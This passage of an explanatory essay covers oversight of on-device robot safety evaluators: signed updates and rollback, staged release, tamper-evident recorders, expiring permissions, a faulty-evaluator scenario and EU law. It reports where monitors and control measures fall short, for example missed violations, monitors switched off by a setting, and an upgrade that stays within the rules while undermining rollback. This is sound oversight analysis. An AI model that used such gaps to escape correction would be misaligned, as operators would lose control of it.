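But 1,000 robots with the same local evaluator share its faults, and the central system that updates them can also fail. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to computers running Windows. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by then about 8.5 million machines had crashed, by Microsoft's estimate. Many couldn't start up properly to receive the correction, so people had to repair them by hand.

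### Sending out a new version

A robot needs a way to tell a genuine update from a forged one. The manufacturer signs each update with a secret key, and the robot checks the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature proves that the file came from someone with the secret key and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the new evaluator works well.

Signatures also complicate rollback, or returning to an earlier version. An attacker could send a robot an old version with a known fault, and the old version's signature would still be valid. Robots therefore often reject any version older than the one installed. To roll back, the manufacturer can sign the old software again under a new version number.

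Staged release limits the damage from a bad update by giving it to a few robots first. If a fault appears in a share $p$ of checks, the chance that it appears at least once in $n$ independent checks is

$$P = 1-(1-p)^n$$

Ten robots make 2,000 checks a day between them. A fault that affects one check in 1,000 has an 86% chance of appearing on the first day, but the drain-cleaner fault, which affects one in 100,000, has only a 2% chance. Even 100 robots running for a week would have only a 75% chance of encountering it. Someone also has to notice the fault when it occurs. People will notice within the hour if a robot keeps stopping for no reason, but if it wrongly approves a bottle, there may be no sign of the error until somebody drinks from the cup.

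*Governed Capability Evolution* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) tested a more thorough procedure on a simulated robot arm that grasped, aligned and placed objects. Software first checks whether a new version of a skill works with the programs that use it, stays within the robot's permissions, behaves acceptably and can be undone. The new version then runs in an isolated test. If it passes, it runs in "shadow" mode, where it gets the same live inputs as the current version but doesn't control the arm. It takes over only after these stages, and a monitor can still restore the old version.

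The initial screening blocked 18 of 24 deliberately faulty upgrades and none of the 18 good ones. Shadow running revealed 40% of the problems found before activation, including every case of unstable retrying. By the last of six rounds of upgrades, the unsafe activation rate was 60% when the team installed every upgrade unchecked and zero with the full procedure.

The safety checks also reduced the benefit of upgrading. The arm succeeded at 65.5% of its tasks without upgrades, 67.4% with checked upgrades and 72.9% with unchecked ones. On these averages, the arm kept only about a quarter of the benefit when upgrades were checked, although the paper says it kept most of it. Even that figure is rough, because the results varied a lot between runs. In another test, the procedure caught every faulty upgrade but apparently rejected 54% to 64% of the good ones. The paper labels this a false-accept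 rate, but its explanation fits false rejections.

Rollback worked in about 80% of attempts. Qin and colleagues give an example of how an upgrade can undermine it. A new grasping skill uses 40% more force and skips an optional alignment check. Each grasp stays within the rules, but the rollback procedure depends on the skipped check.

These tests concerned skills. An evaluator would be easier to run in shadow mode in one respect, because engineers can compare the old and new versions' verdicts without needing the robot to move. However, the robot needs enough memory and processing time to run both versions. An operator with small on-board computers could instead replay recorded images to the new version on a server, though this would reduce privacy somewhat.

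### Recorders and delayed review

An event recorder on the robot can replace some of the provider's central records. It might store the images, the evaluator's verdicts and the software version, along with what the robot did next, which a remote evaluator's provider may never learn. Ten 20-kilobyte images a second take up about 17 gigabytes a day, so a 128-gigabyte memory card would hold a week of continuous recording.

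The recorder also has to resist tampering, since the person with the most to hide may own the robot. One method is to give each record a fingerprint that depends on all the earlier ones:

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1}, r_i)$$

Here $r_i$ is the new record, $h_{i-1}$ is the previous fingerprint and $H$ is a hash function, which turns any amount of data into a short code. Changing an old record changes every later fingerprint. Someone in full control of the recorder could recalculate them all, so the robot should send its latest fingerprint to an outside server whenever it connects. The fingerprint doesn't reveal the images. But if the owner smashes the recorder, or the robot never connects, this method can't recover the evidence.

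Vehicles already carry recorders. TRL, a British transport research organisation, explains that recorders in automated vehicles can log when control passes between the software and a person, and when the vehicle starts a fallback manoeuvre. Investigators can use these logs to establish who was responsible at the time and whether the system followed its procedures. A robot's recorder could similarly log each veto and safe fallback.

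Privacy limits what a recorder should keep. The EU's rules for ordinary car event recorders, published on EUR-Lex, exclude the vehicle's identification number, its location, information about the driver, and the date and time. A robot recorder with the same exclusions would be less intrusive, but investigators would struggle to match an accident to a witness's account. A sensible compromise might be to keep dates but delete images after a few days unless something has gone wrong.

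Robots can also upload flagged episodes once they have a connection. If a robot uploads 30 seconds of video for each of four alarms a day, the provider gets two minutes instead of 16 hours. These clips are good for studying false alarms but much less useful for finding missed dangers, because an evaluator that misses a danger doesn't flag it.

A stronger remote model can look for missed hazards by reviewing a random sample of the checks that raised no alarm. It has no deadline, so it can take 20 seconds over each one. In the fleet of 1,000 robots, reviewing 1% of checks means 2,000 a day, or about 11 hours of computing. At that rate, the reviewer would find the drain-cleaner fault about once every 50 days, even if it recognised every case it reviewed. If it reviewed every check made before a pour, it could find both of each day's mistakes. Targeting the sample helps a lot when engineers know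 where the danger is, but a small random sample is still worth keeping to find hazards nobody has thought of.

Delayed review restores some of the judgement a robot loses by using a small evaluator, but it helps only the next person, because the first resident has already received the cup by the time the review happens.

### Permissions that run out

An operator can limit what an unsupervised robot may do by enforcing permissions on the robot. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that sits between an AI planner and the robot's skills. It checks whether the robot may use a skill in its current setting, monitors the skill as it runs, handles failures, asks a person to approve risky actions and logs its decisions.

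The team ran 1,000 trials with a simulated arm on a mobile base. The program blocked 96.2% of unauthorised actions, the same as two simpler filters that check an action only before it starts. It also detected 61.3% of violations that arose during an action, such as excessive force, which the filters couldn't detect. The robot recovered from 90.7% of failures, although returning to an earlier safe state worked only 53.3% of the time.

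The 61.3% figure is weak evidence of how well real monitoring would work. In the simulation, the researchers chose the probability that the monitor would detect a violation in each setting, and their formula predicts about 60% from those choices. The result for people coming too close was worse, at 24.8%, because the monitor ignored them except in the setting for spaces shared with people. If an engineer left a real robot in its testing mode and went home, the same design would not warn anyone. Control over the settings therefore matters as much as the quality of the monitor, and on an offline robot the owner may have that control.

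The program also blocked every risky request that lacked human approval. But the simulation generated the approvals at random, so this shows that the gate works, not that people would make good approval decisions. The checks before each action took less than a microsecond on average, which is fast enough to run such rules on the robot. As with LabGuard, that figure excludes the time a real robot needs to establish the facts.

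An operator could make each permission expire. A robot might be allowed to pour liquids for 24 hours after its last contact with the operator and to carry laundry for a month. If the operator withdraws a permission while the robot is offline, the robot loses it when the time runs out. The permission has to expire rather than the evaluator, because a robot whose evaluator had expired might carry on without any check. The robot also needs a clock that its owner can't turn back.

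A remote stop works much faster but reaches only connected robots, and it has to trigger a stop that the robot can carry out safely. Someone who stole the operator's key could also use it to halt every robot in a hospital. Blocking one skill is often better than stopping the whole machine, because a robot that can't pour can still deliver towels.

### A faulty evaluator on Monday morning

Suppose an operator with 1,000 care robots discovers at 9 am on Monday that its latest on-device evaluator doesn't recognise a common bleach label. There are 900 robots online and 100 offline.

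The operator can block pouring on the 900 robots within minutes. During the day it can roll them back to the previous evaluator, starting with a small group. If rollback worked as often as in the simulation by Qin and colleagues, 720 robots would have the old version by Tuesday and 180 would need more attention. Replacing an evaluator may be easier than replacing a skill, so the actual success rate could be much higher. Those 180 could keep doing other work as long as the block on pouring holds. Training and testing a corrected evaluator will probably take longer than a day.

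The operator can also search the 900 robots' uploaded records for pours since the faulty release and warn the people affected, but it can't search the offline robots' recorders until those robots reconnect or someone visits them.

For the 100 offline robots, nearly everything depends on what the operator arranged beforehand. The table is based on the assumption that their last connections are spread evenly over the past 30 days and that they all stay offline.

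| Permission to pour lasts | Offline robots that already couldn't pour on Monday | Offline robots that can still pour at 9 am on Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 97 | 0 |
| 7 days | 77 | 20 |
| 30 days | 0 | 97 |
| Without limit | 0 | 100 |

A short permission gives the best protection, but with one, most of the offline robots had stopped pouring long before anyone found a fault. A remote evaluator would have a similar effect. The provider could correct it for everyone on Monday, and the offline robots couldn't have poured at all because they couldn't reach it.

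With a longer permission, the operator has to phone owners to ask them to stop using the robot for drinks, and send technicians to any who don't answer. A technician visiting six homes a day would need more than three days to reach 20 robots and over three weeks to reach all 100.

The tenth of robots that are offline may also account for more than a tenth of the risk. Some are in basements with poor reception, but others may be offline because their owners want to hide how they use them.

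### Access terms as a form of oversight

A developer can also control who gets a model and what they may do with it. Google does this differently for its two robot models, and gives Gemini Robotics On-Device 2 only to selected "trusted testers", according to Google DeepMind. Choosing users in advance makes sense for a model that runs on their machines, because Google may have little chance to see how they use it. The company has evaluated the model mainly on standing two-armed robots and treats the risks of mobile robots as outside its current scope.

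Gemini Robotics ER 2 is more widely available because customers reach it through an API. Its terms forbid safety-critical use, and Google DeepMind lists healthcare and transport as examples. Users must also exercise discretion before using it in commercial or public places. An API provider has at least some chance of enforcing such terms. If an account kept sending pictures of hospital wards, Google could investigate and close the account. But the terms don't physically prevent prohibited use, and a customer could break them for some time before anyone noticed.

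These terms appear to bar the care robot from using ER 2 as the remote model that checks whether a bottle contains bleach. They also seem to conflict with Google's advice to pair On-Device 2 with an embodied reasoning model for semantic safety, since ER 2 is such a model. The terms and the advice are compatible if ER 2 is only an extra precaution and nobody's safety depends on it. A developer who wants to rely on the semantic check needs a different model or different terms.

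### What EU law requires

The EU's Machinery Regulation covers many robots, though not the road risks of ordinary cars. It applies from 20 January 2027, as the Northern Ireland Assembly notes, and replaces a 2006 directive. Under EUR-Lex's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), software that performs a safety function counts as a safety component if a company sells it separately. Manufacturers must account for malicious interference, and their risk assessments must cover the software updates they foresee.

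If an unplanned update creates or increases a hazard and makes significant new protection necessary, whoever made the change must carry out a new conformity assessment, the formal check that a product meets the law. A manufacturer that expects to update its evaluator every month therefore has good reason to cover those updates in the original risk assessment. A hospital that installs its own evaluator could take on some of the manufacturer's duties.

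The regulation also requires a log of safety software versions installed after sale, available for five years after each installation. Machines with self-evolving behaviour must record safety-related decisions and keep the data for a year. Where relevant, autonomous mobile machines need a function that lets a human supervisor receive information and stop them remotely. They must not operate when that function is inactive. The supervisor could be in the same building, so the function doesn't necessarily require a link to the manufacturer.

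The May 2026 text on EUR-Lex requires protective devices to stop moving parts, or keep them from starting, if a component of the device is missing or fails. If a remote evaluator served as such a device, losing the connection would have to stop the machine. The same text requires an unsupervised machine to give a warning sound or light if a fault could endanger people, a simple form of oversight that needs no network.

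The AI Act's rules for high-risk AI would have applied directly to many robot evaluators, but a 2026 EU amendment removed machinery from the Act's direct high-risk regime. The amendment entered into force on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that the European Commission must instead add requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. These must reflect the Act's rules on matters such as risk management, logging, human oversight, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents.

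The amendment, also on EUR-Lex, defines a safety component as including anything intended to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety. An evaluator that looks for bleach seems to meet that definition, wherever it runs. The Act's logging rule, reproduced by Better Regulation, requires a high-risk system to be able to record events that help people identify risks and monitor the product after sale and in operation. A recorder on the robot could log these events without a live connection. The Act's human oversight rule requires that people be able to override or stop the system, which someone standing beside the robot can do if the robot has the right controls.

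The Machinery Regulation may therefore apply to robots without these AI-specific requirements for more than 18 months after January 2027. EUROGIP, a French occupational-risk body, points out that the real level of protection will depend on what the Commission writes. In the meantime, manufacturers can use standards developed for the AI Act. But European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies had published only one, on quality management, after missing deadlines in April and August 2025.

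The Cyber Resilience Act covers the security of products that contain software. As adopted in 2024, it requires manufacturers to report actively exploited vulnerabilities from 11 September 2026, with a first warning within 24 hours. Most of its other duties apply from 11 December 2027. They include providing security updates for a support period that is normally at least five years and, where applicable, installing them automatically by default.

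An evaluator's failure to recognise a bleach label is a security vulnerability only if an attacker can exploit it, so the duty to provide security updates wouldn't necessarily cover Monday's fault. The Act also lets users opt out of automatic updates. A manufacturer that meets all its duties may still have robots in people's homes that it can't correct remotely.
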